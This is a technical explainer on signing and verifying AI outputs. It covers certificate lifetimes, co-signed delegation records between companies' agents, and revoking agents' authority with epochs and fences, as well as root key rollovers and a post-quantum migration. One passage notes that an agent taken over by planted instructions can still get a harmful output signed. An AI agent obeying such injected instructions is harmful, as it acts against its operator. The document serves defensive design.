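The web's remedy is also harder to copy. A website that loses its certificate can install another the same day, with only brief disruption for visitors, whereas Acme can't replace the signatures on pictures that people have already downloaded. C2PA should therefore be slower than a browser maker to remove a whole root, but just as quick to block a single bad key.

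### Revocation and short lifetimes

Short-lived certificates avoid most of these delays for operators' keys, because a stolen key with a ten-minute certificate soon becomes useless without any announcement. Expiry also works in programs such as curl, which check a certificate's dates but not whether it has been revoked. A short lifetime is therefore more dependable against ordinary theft of a signing key than any of the five methods in the table above.

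Short certificate lifetimes do little against a stolen issuer key, because the thief can issue a new ten-minute certificate whenever the old one expires. The issuer's own certificate would have to be short-lived too. If eMudhra's and Sectigo's roots had certified the eight issuers for only 90 days from 30 April 2025, the certificates would have expired on 29 July 2025, 445 days before Wayne's report. But the roots' keepers would then have had to use their most valuable keys about four times a year. Each new issuer key would also have needed another ceremony, and eMudhra made its mistake during a ceremony.

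Expiry also can't withdraw an existing signature. Nikon's camera signed false pictures with a safe key and a current certificate. Even if the certificate had lasted only ten minutes, a false picture time-stamped in those ten minutes would pass for as long as verifiers accepted the time-stamp, unless the certificate was revoked. A browser can discard the record of a revoked certificate once the certificate expires, but a verifier of old pictures has to keep that record for as long as people might present pictures signed with it.

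The two methods work better together. Suppose Acme finds that its software signed false pictures for an hour on 20 March. If Acme uses one certificate for 90 days, Issuer A has to choose a cut-off date and reject everything signed after it. If Acme instead uses a new key and certificate every ten minutes, Issuer A can revoke the six or seven certificates from that hour without affecting the rest of the day's pictures.

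## Who must approve a new link when AI agents delegate?

Acme's harbour picture came from one company, so the newspaper had one signer to check. But an AI agent may share a job with agents at other companies, and it often chooses them while the job is running. Suppose the newspaper's agent needs a poster for an exhibition. It finds Acme's agent in a directory and asks for the artwork, and Acme's agent then orders the printing from another company, Inkwell. Nobody planned this chain, no certificate authority took part in it, and Acme can't use its signing certificate to vouch for Inkwell's key.

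If the poster turns out to be libellous, an investigator will want to know which company released the artwork and whether the newspaper commissioned it. Acme's signature is good evidence that Acme released it. But the only evidence of the commission may be a record that Acme alone signed, and a thief with Acme's key could have produced the same record.

The common agent protocols don't specify who must approve a new link. Agent2Agent (A2A) carries tasks between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that when one agent passes a task to another, neither protocol checks the first agent's authority or records the delegation for an audit. He cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required callers to authenticate. MCP now has an optional login system, but it identifies only the last caller in a chain.

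### What each operator signs

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares three ways to record such a chain without a shared authority or a public log. In all three, the operator's software signs each output before anyone else receives it. The agent never holds the signing key or fills in the signed fields, so someone who takes over the agent with planted instructions can't falsify the record. They can still get a harmful output signed.

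The signed record contains:

- the operator's name, with identifiers for the system and for the running copy of the agent
- the times when the record was created and when it expires
- a hash of the output, and a label for what the hash covers, such as one turn of a conversation or one tool call
- a reference to the parent's record, the number of steps back to the start of the chain, and the evidence for the link
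- a random number, so that a verifier can spot a record it has already seen
- details of the agent's history, such as whether it is new or a branch of an earlier one, and optional policy fields

The step count lets a verifier reject a chain if someone has removed records from it. The prototype signs the labels but can't check the order of turns or of streamed text, so the labels provide less assurance than they seem to.

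The expiry time is awkward in a design meant for investigations after an incident, because the verifier checks it and Liu and Yu include no trusted time-stamp. An investigator who checks the record after that time would need other evidence of when the operator signed.

### Three ways to link the records

In the linked list, Acme's record *v*<sub>B</sub> contains *H*(*v*<sub>A</sub>), the hash of the newspaper's record *v*<sub>A</sub>, and Acme signs the whole record. If anyone later changes the newspaper's record or removes a record from the middle of the chain, the hashes no longer match. Signatures without these hashes would not reveal a missing record, because each remaining signature would still pass.

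In the Merkle chain, Acme's record contains the root hash of a Merkle tree of all the records so far. Acme could use it to prove that one earlier company was in the chain without showing the others. Liu and Yu's verifier checks the complete chain, so such a proof doesn't help.

In both designs, only Acme signs the link. The newspaper's record isn't secret, so anyone with Acme's key can hash that record and claim the newspaper as a parent.

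The co-signed graph requires the newspaper's signature as well. Acme's software prepares its record with the list of link signatures left empty. Call this version *v̄*<sub>B</sub>. Both companies then sign the same transcript,

*τ* = (tag, *H*(*v*<sub>A</sub>), *v̄*<sub>B</sub>),

where the tag marks the data as a delegation link, so that nobody can pass off the signature as something else in another protocol. Acme adds both signatures, Sign(*sk*<sub>A</sub>, *τ*) and Sign(*sk*<sub>B</sub>, *τ*), to its record and signs the completed record.

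Liu and Yu prove a theorem about an attacker who has the child's key but not the parent's. The attacker may collect any number of genuine link signatures from the parent, and wins if a verifier accepts a link the parent never signed. In the co-signed graph, an accepted link must include the parent's signature over the link's exact transcript, so the attacker would have to forge a signature or find two records with the same hash. The proof assumes both are infeasible. The attacker always wins against the linked list or the Merkle chain.

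The result for other thefts depends on whose key is missing:

| Keys the thief has | What the thief tries to do | Linked list and Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's | Name the newspaper as the source of a job it never gave | Accepted | Rejected |
| The newspaper's | Change the newspaper's record after Acme has linked to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Acme's | Rewrite a run of records that all belong to Acme | Accepted | Accepted |
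| Both | Invent a job between the two companies | Accepted | Accepted |

A second signature adds nothing when Acme passes work between its own agents, because Acme would make both signatures. When work passes between companies, I expect an investigator to insist on a second signature, since the record may determine which company gets the blame.

The protection also requires the newspaper's software to refuse any job its own agent didn't start, because a thief with Acme's key can still ask that software to approve a false link. The transcript includes a hash of the output, so the newspaper can sign only after the output exists. It can refuse to sign for the finished artwork, but Acme's agent may already have spent money or called other services.

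### What the tests showed

Liu and Yu tested their verifier on 27,000 altered chains, and it accepted none. The alterations included inserting a record with no genuine parent, removing a record from the middle of a chain, moving a record to another chain, changing an ancestor and adding more children than a parent allowed. The result shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't measure the strength of the signatures. It also doesn't cover stolen keys, because all the keys were secret in these trials.

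The extra signature makes checking slower. On a laptop, checking the ancestry took an average of 24.3 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle chain and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These times don't include the checks on each record's main signature and output. The co-signed graph takes about 20 times as long as the linked list, but half a millisecond per hop is very little compared with the time a language model takes to write an answer.

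A live test by Liu and Yu supports this. A parent program found a child agent through A2A, the child called a tool through MCP, and a language model on the same laptop wrote the output. They ran 30 tasks in each condition. Tasks averaged 770.8 milliseconds with no signed evidence and 813.1 with the co-signed graph, an increase of 5.5%. The linked list averaged 826.2 milliseconds although it does less work, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. All the genuine chains passed. When they made a false claim with only the child's key, the linked list accepted it and the co-signed graph rejected it.

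The researchers also ran the co-signed graph on three Amazon servers in separate data-centre zones. All 1,000 chains passed, and creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average. But the researchers controlled all three servers, and the timings exclude encrypted connections and hardware key storage.

The larger drawback is that the parent must be online to sign. If the newspaper's signing service is down, Acme can't complete the link and the delegation fails. Suppose a job crosses five links between companies, and each parent's service is available 99.5% of the time. If failures are independent, all five are available at once about 97.5% of the time.

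The design also relies on a trusted registry of operators' keys, so someone must decide who belongs in the registry. An attacker who can register looks the same as an honest operator. The prototype can block a key at one verifier, but it has no production system for rotating keys or telling other verifiers about a block.

### Approval in advance, or through an issuer

The newspaper could avoid the wait by approving the delegation before the work starts. In Prakash's protocol, each agent that passes on a task adds a signed block to a token, without involving an issuer. The block identifies the next agent and the purpose, and it can only narrow the permissions in the block before it. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time.

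A thief with Acme's key can't invent a commission under this system, because the newspaper must have signed the block that names Acme. But if the thief also has a valid token, he can use it for work the newspaper never saw, up to the token's limits. Acme may add a hash of the result at the end, but the newspaper doesn't sign it. For a costly job, the newspaper could sign a permission beforehand and the link afterwards.

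Other designs bring an issuer back into the chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose that an agent exchange its token at an authorisation server before it calls the next service. In the stronger versions, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the receiver can sign an acknowledgement that it accepted the task. The server has to check that the tokens in an exchange come from the same job, because otherwise an intermediary could combine two genuine tokens into a chain that never existed. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, due to expire on 17 December 2026.

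*InterSAGE* (2026) gives the issuer more control. A central program checks every request to create a child agent and refuses any request that would give the child wider powers or a later expiry date than its parent. These systems suit companies that already share an issuer. The newspaper, Acme and Inkwell would first have to agree on an issuer.

### Taking back authority

An operator may want to withdraw a delegation because of a theft or a change of plans. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) distinguishes three things the operator might withdraw. Its system lets organisations such as hospitals run computations on one another's data without moving it. An issuer signs a token listing what its holder may do, and the holder proves control of its own key with each request. The receiving hospital checks everything against keys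 it has already stored.

| What the organisation withdraws | Effect | What verifiers need |
|---|---|---|
| An issuer's key | Nobody can use the key to create new tokens that verifiers accept | An updated set of trusted keys |
| One token | The holder loses a permission before it expires | A notice of withdrawal, or tokens that expire quickly |
| A delegation link | Later tokens that depend on the link lose their basis | A notice of withdrawal, or delegated tokens that expire quickly |

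The prototype has expiry dates and key rotation, but it can't immediately withdraw a token or a link. Fenoglio and Treleaven leave that to future work. Immediate withdrawal conflicts with their aim of letting each hospital decide without consulting anyone, because a token signed before a withdrawal can't contain any record of it. The hospital would have to get that information from another source, as with certificate revocation.

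Rules for withdrawing a link also need to cover who else should lose authority. Suppose the newspaper's news desk and its events team have each allowed Acme's agent to order posters. If the news desk withdraws its permission, Acme's agent should still be able to order for the events team. InterSAGE would revoke everything below a revoked parent, which works when each agent has only one parent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a more exact rule for cases where any one parent's approval is enough. Let *G* be the graph of all delegations, and let reach(*G*) be the set of agents with at least one unbroken path from a root. Withdrawing link *e* should remove

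*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which is the set of agents whose every path used *e*. In the poster example, this set is empty.

In one experiment, researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals on delegation records from test workflows. In 320 of them, the agent had another valid parent. The exact rule kept all 320 agents authorised, while revoking everything below the link cut off all 320. Revoking only within one operator's own systems missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another operator.

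When several parties withdraw at once, software needs to calculate the effect of their withdrawals together. If the news desk and the events team both withdraw, neither withdrawal alone removes Acme's agent, so software that calculates each one separately and adds the results will still treat the agent as authorised when nobody authorises it. On randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have been removed in about 21% of cases.

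The rule identifies who should lose authority, but verifiers still have to learn of the withdrawal. Liu and colleagues suggest planning for the delay by multiplying an agent's rate of actions by the time its withdrawn permission stays usable. If an agent acts twice a second, verifiers store permissions for five minutes, and notice of the withdrawal takes another minute to arrive, the agent could take 720 actions after the withdrawal.

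### Why cancelling a task is not enough

A cancel button may not solve this. *Airlock* (2026) notes that under A2A an agent attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls in six widely used agent frameworks, and none reliably stopped every action. In some cases, a tool finished its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks could pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, a parallel action could go ahead during the pause, so a refusal came too late to prevent it.

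Zhu and Wang (*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, 2026) separate withdrawing a grant from stopping its effects. Each root grant has a numbered epoch. To withdraw a grant, the root's ledger permanently retires the current number and moves to the next, a step they call a cut. After the cut, nobody can create or extend authority under the old number. The new number doesn't give anyone authority until the root makes a new grant.

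The cut doesn't stop jobs that are already waiting elsewhere. Each service that can carry out an action must also install a fence, a rule in its own system that rejects anything under the old number. The withdrawal is complete only when all of these are true:

- Every service on an agreed list has installed its fence.
- Each relevant action that a service accepted before its fence has a signed receipt.
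- Every remaining task, token or scheduled job under the old grant has ended, can have no further effect, or has moved to another valid grant.
- Every message that was in transit at the cut has been accepted by a listed service, rejected or allowed to expire.

The last condition covers jobs in transit between two companies. A job could leave the first company's queue just before that company checks it and reach the second company's queue just after the second company checks, so both would honestly report an empty queue.

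A verifier examines the evidence and returns one of three results: the withdrawal is complete, something is known to still be active, or the evidence is insufficient. Missing evidence never counts as a completed withdrawal, no matter how long the verifier waits.

### A poster order in the queue

Suppose the news desk's grant to the newspaper's agent has epoch 7. That agent has passed the work to Acme's agent, which has placed an order for 20,000 posters in Inkwell's queue. Inkwell will start printing at 18:00. At 17:00, the news desk withdraws the grant.

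| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | The newspaper's ledger retires epoch 7 and moves to epoch 8 | The order is still in Inkwell's queue |
| 17:01 | Acme's agent tries to pass proofreading to another agent under epoch 7 | The newspaper's issuer refuses |
| 17:02 | Inkwell's system approves a test print under epoch 7 | The test print goes ahead, because Inkwell has no fence yet |
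| 17:04 | Inkwell installs its fence | Inkwell rejects epoch 7 from now on, and signs a receipt for the test print |
| 18:00 | The poster order reaches the front of the queue | Inkwell rejects it |

The newspaper can confirm the withdrawal before 18:00 if Inkwell has shown that the fence blocks the queued order and Acme has accounted for everything on its side. If the news desk had only cancelled the task, or had retired the epoch without getting Inkwell to install a fence, the posters could still have been printed.

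If the events team still wants the posters, Inkwell can move the order to that team's grant, provided the grant is current and sufficient by itself. Zhu and Wang require a fresh authorisation check, a receipt and no change to the order. The agent's other permission doesn't automatically cover the old order. If the order had needed approval from both teams, it would have to stop.

Withdrawing the grant doesn't make earlier records false. If the newspaper co-signed the link for Acme's artwork at 16:30, that record still shows that the newspaper approved the link, even though Acme's agent can no longer act on the grant.

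The fence works here only because Inkwell checks authority again when printing starts. If Inkwell made its final check when it accepted an order into the queue, the posters would be printed, and the newspaper would get a receipt instead of a cancellation. A company that wants to be able to withdraw jobs should therefore ask its suppliers when they make their final check.

Zhu and Wang tested this distinction with a program that had scheduled an action before they intervened. The action went ahead in both trials with cancellation alone and in the one trial with a cut but no fence. It failed in both trials with a cut and a fence, after a restart, and when a second process held out-of-date information. All 17 test cases, including these, gave the expected result. The tests ran on the researchers' own software and contacted no outside service, so they don't show that companies such as Inkwell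 are able or willing to install fences.

Two of the method's requirements are hard to meet when agents choose their partners as they go. The agreed list must include every service the old grant could reach, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unlisted printer that Acme's agent found for itself. Every new delegation must also go through the root's issuer, or the cut can't block it. The co-signed graph and Prakash's tokens were designed to avoid contacting the issuer, so an operator that uses them gives up some of its power to stop new links immediately.

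Short-lived permissions are a simpler partial answer. If the newspaper's grant lasted ten minutes and the newspaper stopped renewing it at 17:00, it would expire by 17:10, and Inkwell would reject the order at 18:00 without needing a withdrawal notice. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related system in which a child agent's credential works only while its parent keeps proving it is still running. Both methods require Inkwell to check when printing starts, and both would stop a legitimate job if the newspaper's server went down that afternoon.

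## How are roots and issuers replaced without losing old records?

An agent's ten-minute permission can be left to expire, because nobody needs it once the job is over. Roots and issuers also have to be replaced eventually, but people may want to check the records signed under them decades later. Their operators have to move new signatures to a new key without a gap, and verifiers have to keep enough of the old chain to check earlier signatures.

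### A calendar for issuers and roots

An issuer should never grant a certificate that outlasts its own, so it has to stop issuing some time before its own certificate expires. If an issuer grants certificates of lifetime *L* for a period *P*<sub>issuer</sub>, its own certificate has to last

*V*<sub>issuer</sub> = *P*<sub>issuer</sub> + *L*.

A root certifies issuers instead of operators, so the same reasoning gives

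*V*<sub>root</sub> = *P*<sub>root</sub> + *V*<sub>issuer</sub> = *P*<sub>root</sub> + *P*<sub>issuer</sub> + *L*.

Issuer A's certificate lasts 1,826 days and Acme's certificates last 90, so Issuer A can issue for 1,736 days, until 3 October 2030. Root R lasts 20 years and can certify five-year issuers for the first 15. This calendar adds overlaps, with an invented Issuer B and Root S as the successors:

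| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2030 | Root R certifies Issuer B until 1 July 2035, and Issuer B starts issuing |
| 3 October 2030 | Issuer A issues its last 90-day certificates |
| 1 January 2031 | Issuer A and the last certificates below it expire |
| 1 January 2038 | Root S's keepers publish its key, and verifier makers start to install it |
| 1 January 2041 | Root R certifies its last five-year issuer, and Root S takes over |
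| 3 October 2045 | The last issuer under Root R stops issuing |
| 1 January 2046 | Root R and everything below it expire |

The two issuers overlap for 94 days in 2030. If some verifiers reject Issuer B's certificates, Acme can go back to Issuer A while somebody finds the fault. Root S needs a much longer overlap because every verifier has to install it, whereas Issuer B's certificate is included in each record. If C2PA lists Issuer A and not Root R, however, Issuer B needs its own entry, and verifiers need the new list before Acme switches. Listing issuers separately makes it easier to remove a bad one in an emergency, but it slows down routine replacements.

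The longer signing certificates last, the earlier an issuer has to stop granting them. If Acme's certificates lasted a year, Issuer A would have to stop on 1 January 2030. A 90-day issuer would limit the damage if its key were stolen, but it could grant 90-day certificates only on its first day. It could grant ten-day certificates for its first 80 days. An authority that wants short-lived issuers therefore also has to shorten the certificates they grant.

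### What to destroy and what to keep

Issuer A stops certifying keys on 3 October 2030, but its keepers need the private key for another 90 days because they may have to revoke a certificate before the last one expires. After 1 January 2031 they should destroy the private key and every backup so that no one can steal it. Verifiers can still check the newspaper's old signatures, because they need only public keys.

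Time-stamp authorities have even more reason to destroy retired keys, because a thief can use an old time-stamp key to backdate forgeries long after its certificate has expired. If Authority T destroys its key on retiring it, the attack works only if the thief copied the key earlier or can calculate it.

To check the harbour picture in 2050, the newspaper needs:

- Acme's and Issuer A's certificates, which are in the file
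- Root R's public key, which is not
- evidence that Issuer A had not revoked Acme's certificate, and that Root R had not revoked Issuer A's
- the time-stamp and the certificates behind it
- the trust-list entries, with their dates, that covered Root R and Authority T on 1 March 2027.

Root R's public key may be the easiest of these to lose. A browser maker can delete an expired root because the browser no longer needs it, but a verifier of old records has to keep the root and mark it with an end date, as C2PA's list does. If the list's publisher deleted retired authorities, the record on the harbour picture would drop from Trusted to Valid, although the record itself had not changed.

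### Cross-signing, and two roots that expired

Suppose a museum in 2042 uses a verifier last updated in 2035. It holds Root R but not Root S. Root R's keepers can certify Root S's key as if it belonged to an ordinary issuer. Acme's software includes this extra certificate in each record. An up-to-date verifier holds Root S and stops there, while the museum's verifier uses the extra certificate to continue to Root R.

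Cross-signing needs no change to the old verifier, so it is the only common method that works for software nobody maintains. But it stops working when Root R or the extra certificate expires, and in two incidents on the web, verifiers handled the expiry badly.

AddTrust, an old root that had cross-signed newer roots belonging to the certificate authority Sectigo, expired on 30 May 2020. Current browsers already held a newer root and used that instead. Older versions of OpenSSL and GnuTLS, two libraries that many servers use, followed the chain exactly as the website sent it, reached the expired root and reported an error. Many of these machines also held the newer root, but the libraries did not look for a shorter path to it. This caused outages at payment services and other businesses whose programs connect to one another without a browser.

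A similar problem followed on 30 September 2021, when DST Root CA X3 expired. Let's Encrypt had relied on it for years because old devices did not hold Let's Encrypt's own root. The largest group of these devices was phones running Android versions before 7.1.1. Android does not enforce the end date on a root, so the DST root's owner, IdenTrust, gave Let's Encrypt's root a cross-certificate that lasted until 2024, three years longer than the root that had signed it. The old phones kept working, but the longer chain led programs with old copies of OpenSSL to the expired root. OpenSSL did enforce the end date, so these programs failed much as they had in 2020.

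A website's owner could usually repair either fault by removing one certificate from what the site sent, but Acme can't edit pictures on other people's disks. A verifier of AI outputs therefore has to try every route to a root it accepts, including routes the signer didn't suggest. If it enforces a root's end date at all, it should compare that date with the record's time-stamp, not the present day.

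### Approval by several keyholders

Anyone who steals Root R's key can immediately cross-sign a false root. The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software updates safely, reduces this risk by dividing the root's authority among several keys. Sigstore uses the framework to tell verifiers which keys to accept.

The root is a numbered file. Version *N* lists a set of keys, *K*<sub>*N*</sub>, and a threshold, *t*<sub>*N*</sub>. A verifier that holds version *N* accepts version *N* + 1 only if

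- at least *t*<sub>*N*</sub> of the keys in *K*<sub>*N*</sub> have signed it, and
- at least *t*<sub>*N*+1</sub> of the keys in *K*<sub>*N*+1</sub> have signed it.

The previous keepers approve the change by signing with the old keys. The new keepers also sign, to show that they hold the keys listed for them, so that nobody hands the root over to keys that don't work.

Suppose version 7 lists keys *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, with a threshold of three. If *e*'s holder leaves and *f* joins, signatures from *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy both tests. Replacing *a*, *b* and *c* with *f*, *g* and *h* would take at least four signatures. Keys *d* and *e* count toward both tests, but the old list and the new list each need one more signature.

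Sigstore began with five keyholders and a threshold of three. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, thieves would get three in the same year about once in 100,000 years, compared with once in 100 years for a single key. The real chance is higher because keyholders may share a weakness, such as the same model of hardware key. A threshold also protects against accidents, since the group can lose two keys and still approve a new version.

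A verifier that has been switched off for years can catch up. If it holds version 5 of the root file and the current version is 8, it downloads 6, 7 and 8 in turn and checks each against the one before. Only version 8 has to be unexpired. The project must therefore keep every old version available for as long as such verifiers exist. Keyholders must also destroy retired keys, because a thief with three keys from version 5 could forge a version 6 and send it to a verifier that still holds version 5.

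The same system distributes a file listing Sigstore's certificate authorities, logs and time-stamp authorities, with the dates when Sigstore used each one. Retired keys stay in the file, so verifiers can still check signatures made while those keys were in use. Threshold approval and dated entries together suit archives better than cross-signing does, as long as the verifier gets updates.

### The waiting period in the internet's name system

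The domain name system, which translates names such as acme.example into network addresses, has a root key too. ICANN, which coordinates the system, uses it to sign the keys at the top. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, trace signed answers back to it. Nobody could install a new root key by hand on every resolver, so many resolvers follow RFC 5011, a standard that lets them trust a new key after a delay if the old key has signed it.

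According to DNS-OARC, an association for people who run name servers, the replacement goes in this order:

1. ICANN adds the new key to the published set of keys, and the old key signs the set.
2. Resolvers watch the new key for a while and then accept it.
3. The new key takes over the signing, while the old one stays in the set.
4. ICANN marks the old key as revoked, and resolvers stop trusting it.
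5. ICANN removes the old key from the set.

The wait in step 2 is at least 30 days. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the rule, which also requires a resolver to see the new key in at least two valid sets. If the key disappears from a valid set during the wait, the resolver starts again. A thief with the old key could publish another key, but ICANN would have 30 days to notice and revoke the stolen key before resolvers accepted the thief's. The thief could still forge answers with the stolen key in the meantime. ICANN can revoke the stolen key without breaking the system only if resolvers already trust a replacement.

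ICANN planned its first root change for 11 October 2017 but postponed it by a year after some resolvers began sending confusing reports of which root keys they held. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that some resolvers reported keys that ICANN had never used for the root. Others seemed to contradict themselves, possibly because several resolvers shared one internet address. ICANN and its partner Verisign used the year to contact software developers who had neglected to add the new key to their programs.

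ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) records that the change went ahead on 11 October 2018 at 16:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. A few problems had come up, but none was close to serious enough for ICANN to consider going back to the old key.

ICANN then planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted its key ceremonies in 2021. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but never used it, because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the hardware modules that held it. The next key, generated in April 2024, is stored in another vendor's modules. Anyone planning a 20-year root for AI outputs faces the same difficulty, since the root will probably outlast several generations of the hardware that protects it.

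The 2024 key appeared in the published set on 11 January 2025. A month later, most of the resolvers that send reports accepted it, and after about 500 days more than 95% did. It took over signing on 11 October 2026, and four days later ICANN announced that the change had finished as planned, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems.

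For the last two steps of the replacement, IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the root, plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March 2027, according to its page *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Until it is revoked, the old key remains a valid trust anchor even though it no longer signs anything. IANA now plans to publish each new key about two years before using it, partly so that a trusted spare is ready if the current key fails.

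About 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still held the original 2010 key in July 2026, seven years after ICANN had revoked it. Automatic replacement had missed them, and anyone who obtained the 2010 private key could probably deceive them.

The waiting period works less well for a program that checks AI outputs. A resolver usually runs day and night, so it detects the new key when it appears, but a newspaper might open its verifier twice a year and miss the whole transition. Resolvers also need only current answers, so ICANN can delete an old root within months of retiring it. A verifier of signed pictures has to keep the old root in some form to check older pictures.

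| Method | What an old verifier needs | What a thief with one old root key can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-signing | Nothing, until the old root or the extra certificate expires | Certify a false root immediately |
| Threshold approval | A connection, and every version it has missed | Nothing alone, if the threshold is above one |
| Waiting period | To be running and connected during the wait | Forge immediately, and install a lasting key of his own unless the owner reacts within 30 days |

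C2PA could imitate the name system's reports, because editing programs can now note which version of the trust list they used. Before retiring an old root, C2PA could sample recent pictures to estimate roughly how many editing programs had received the new one.

### The replacement of C2PA's interim list

C2PA has already replaced a whole trust list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The interim trust list* explains how the earlier one worked. One file listed individual signing certificates, a second listed certificate authorities, and a third listed the purposes a certificate could be marked for. Signers emailed C2PA to ask to be added. Once a signer was listed, Verify, C2PA's public website for checking files, showed the signer's name instead of a message that the signer was unknown.

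C2PA froze this list on 1 January 2026 but did not cancel it. Companies can use the certificates until they expire. If someone signed a picture while the certificate was valid, C2PA promises that the picture "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model".

Once the certificate has expired, the promise holds only for pictures with a time-stamp that the verifier still accepts. If a verifier kept the interim list but dropped the roots that the old time-stamps depend on, it would reject many of the pictures the promise covers.

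C2PA says that verifier makers "are encouraged to begin distinguishing" between signatures under the interim list and those under the newer one. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that verifiers may consult both lists but "must distinguish" between them. The stricter version is better for readers because the newer list covers products that have passed C2PA's evaluation, while joining the interim list took only an email and a review of the certificate. Without separate labels, readers will assume that the older signatures also come from evaluated products.

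The move was still incomplete in February 2026, and Verify continued to use the interim list. The Content Authenticity Initiative had promised in November 2025 to update the site "soon", but by February it said "at some point". If Verify used only the interim list, it would have reported a picture from a newly approved product as coming from an unknown signer.

The freeze may also leave verifiers exposed to stolen keys. C2PA says it will make no updates to the interim list, which, taken literally, rules out removals. The list includes authorities as well as single certificates, and an authority can certify new keys after the freeze. If someone stole an authority's key in 2027, verifiers that still used the frozen list would accept the thief's certificates. C2PA could limit this risk by setting a cut-off on the day the last legitimate interim certificate expires. Verifiers would then accept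 a signature under the old list only if it had a reliable time-stamp from before that day.

### When an algorithm weakens

A planned replacement depends on the old key staying secure while the new one takes over. But sometimes mathematicians find a weakness in the algorithm behind the key, which puts every key that uses the algorithm at risk at once, whatever its expiry date.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST,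 the US standards agency. The algorithms in those standards rely on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had expected to move to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

The US National Security Agency had urged faster migration three days earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also wants operators to build systems that let them easily swap one algorithm for another. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice on what to assume about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic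 Curve cryptography".

If Prince is right, the advice applies to every ordinary C2PA signature. Version 2.2 of the standard, from May 2025, allows RSA and two kinds of elliptic-curve signature, and a large quantum computer could break them all. C2PA can make the change in stages by adding a post-quantum algorithm to its allowed list, waiting for verifiers to support it, and then moving the older algorithms to its deprecated list.

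Verifiers have to change before signers do, because an old verifier will reject a signature it can't read. But switching gives Acme little protection while verifiers still accept new signatures made with the old algorithm, because a forger who could calculate Acme's old key, or Root R's, would keep using that algorithm. The protection begins only when verifiers reject signatures made with the old algorithm that lack good evidence of an earlier date.

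Both changes of the name system's root key so far replaced one RSA key with another, so the root's algorithm has never changed. In February 2026, ICANN proposed moving to ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and its security committee supports the change (Hardaker, 2026, *SAC133*). ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises 12 public comments, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns. The comment period closed eight months before the December announcements. If ICANN goes ahead, it will replace one algorithm on Prince's list with another and will need a second change to adopt a post-quantum one.

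*MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a review by MITRE, a US research organisation, which found that products already offered post-quantum key exchange, which sets up the secret key for an encrypted connection, while signatures lagged. Engineers had a good reason to start with key exchange, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the algorithm. A website's signature only has to resist forgery at the moment someone connects. The signature on an AI output has to resist forgery for longer, since people may still rely in 2050 on one made in 2027.

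Size is another obstacle. An ECDSA P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, and a public key takes about the same. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312. Acme's record contains three certificates, counting the time-stamp authority's, and two further signatures. Switching them all to ML-DSA would increase the total size of the keys and signatures from about half a kilobyte to 16 kilobytes. That adds less than half a percent to a four-megabyte picture, but for a chatbot's one-line answer, the signature would be much larger than the text.

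A signer who doesn't yet trust ML-DSA can combine it with an older algorithm. *Two Signatures, One Certificate* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), a post from the cryptography company wolfSSL, describes a new internet standard that joins ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve algorithm in one key and one signature, so a forger has to break both. The older signature adds at most a few hundred bytes, but verifiers need new software to read the combined form.

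All three ways of replacing a root use the old keys to authenticate the new ones, so they become unreliable if the replacement starts too late. A forger who can calculate the old keys can cross-sign a false post-quantum root, produce three of five approvals, or publish a new key and wait out the 30 days. Verifiers would then have to get the new root another way, and an ordinary software update would not help if its signature used the broken algorithm.

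Root R's keepers could prepare for this by publishing a hash of the next root's public key years in advance. Verifiers would store the hash with Root R and later accept only a key that matched it. A forger who had broken the signature algorithm would still have to break the hash function. KERI, the system in which each key signs a transfer to the next, protects its transfers this way.

### New time-stamps before the old algorithm fails

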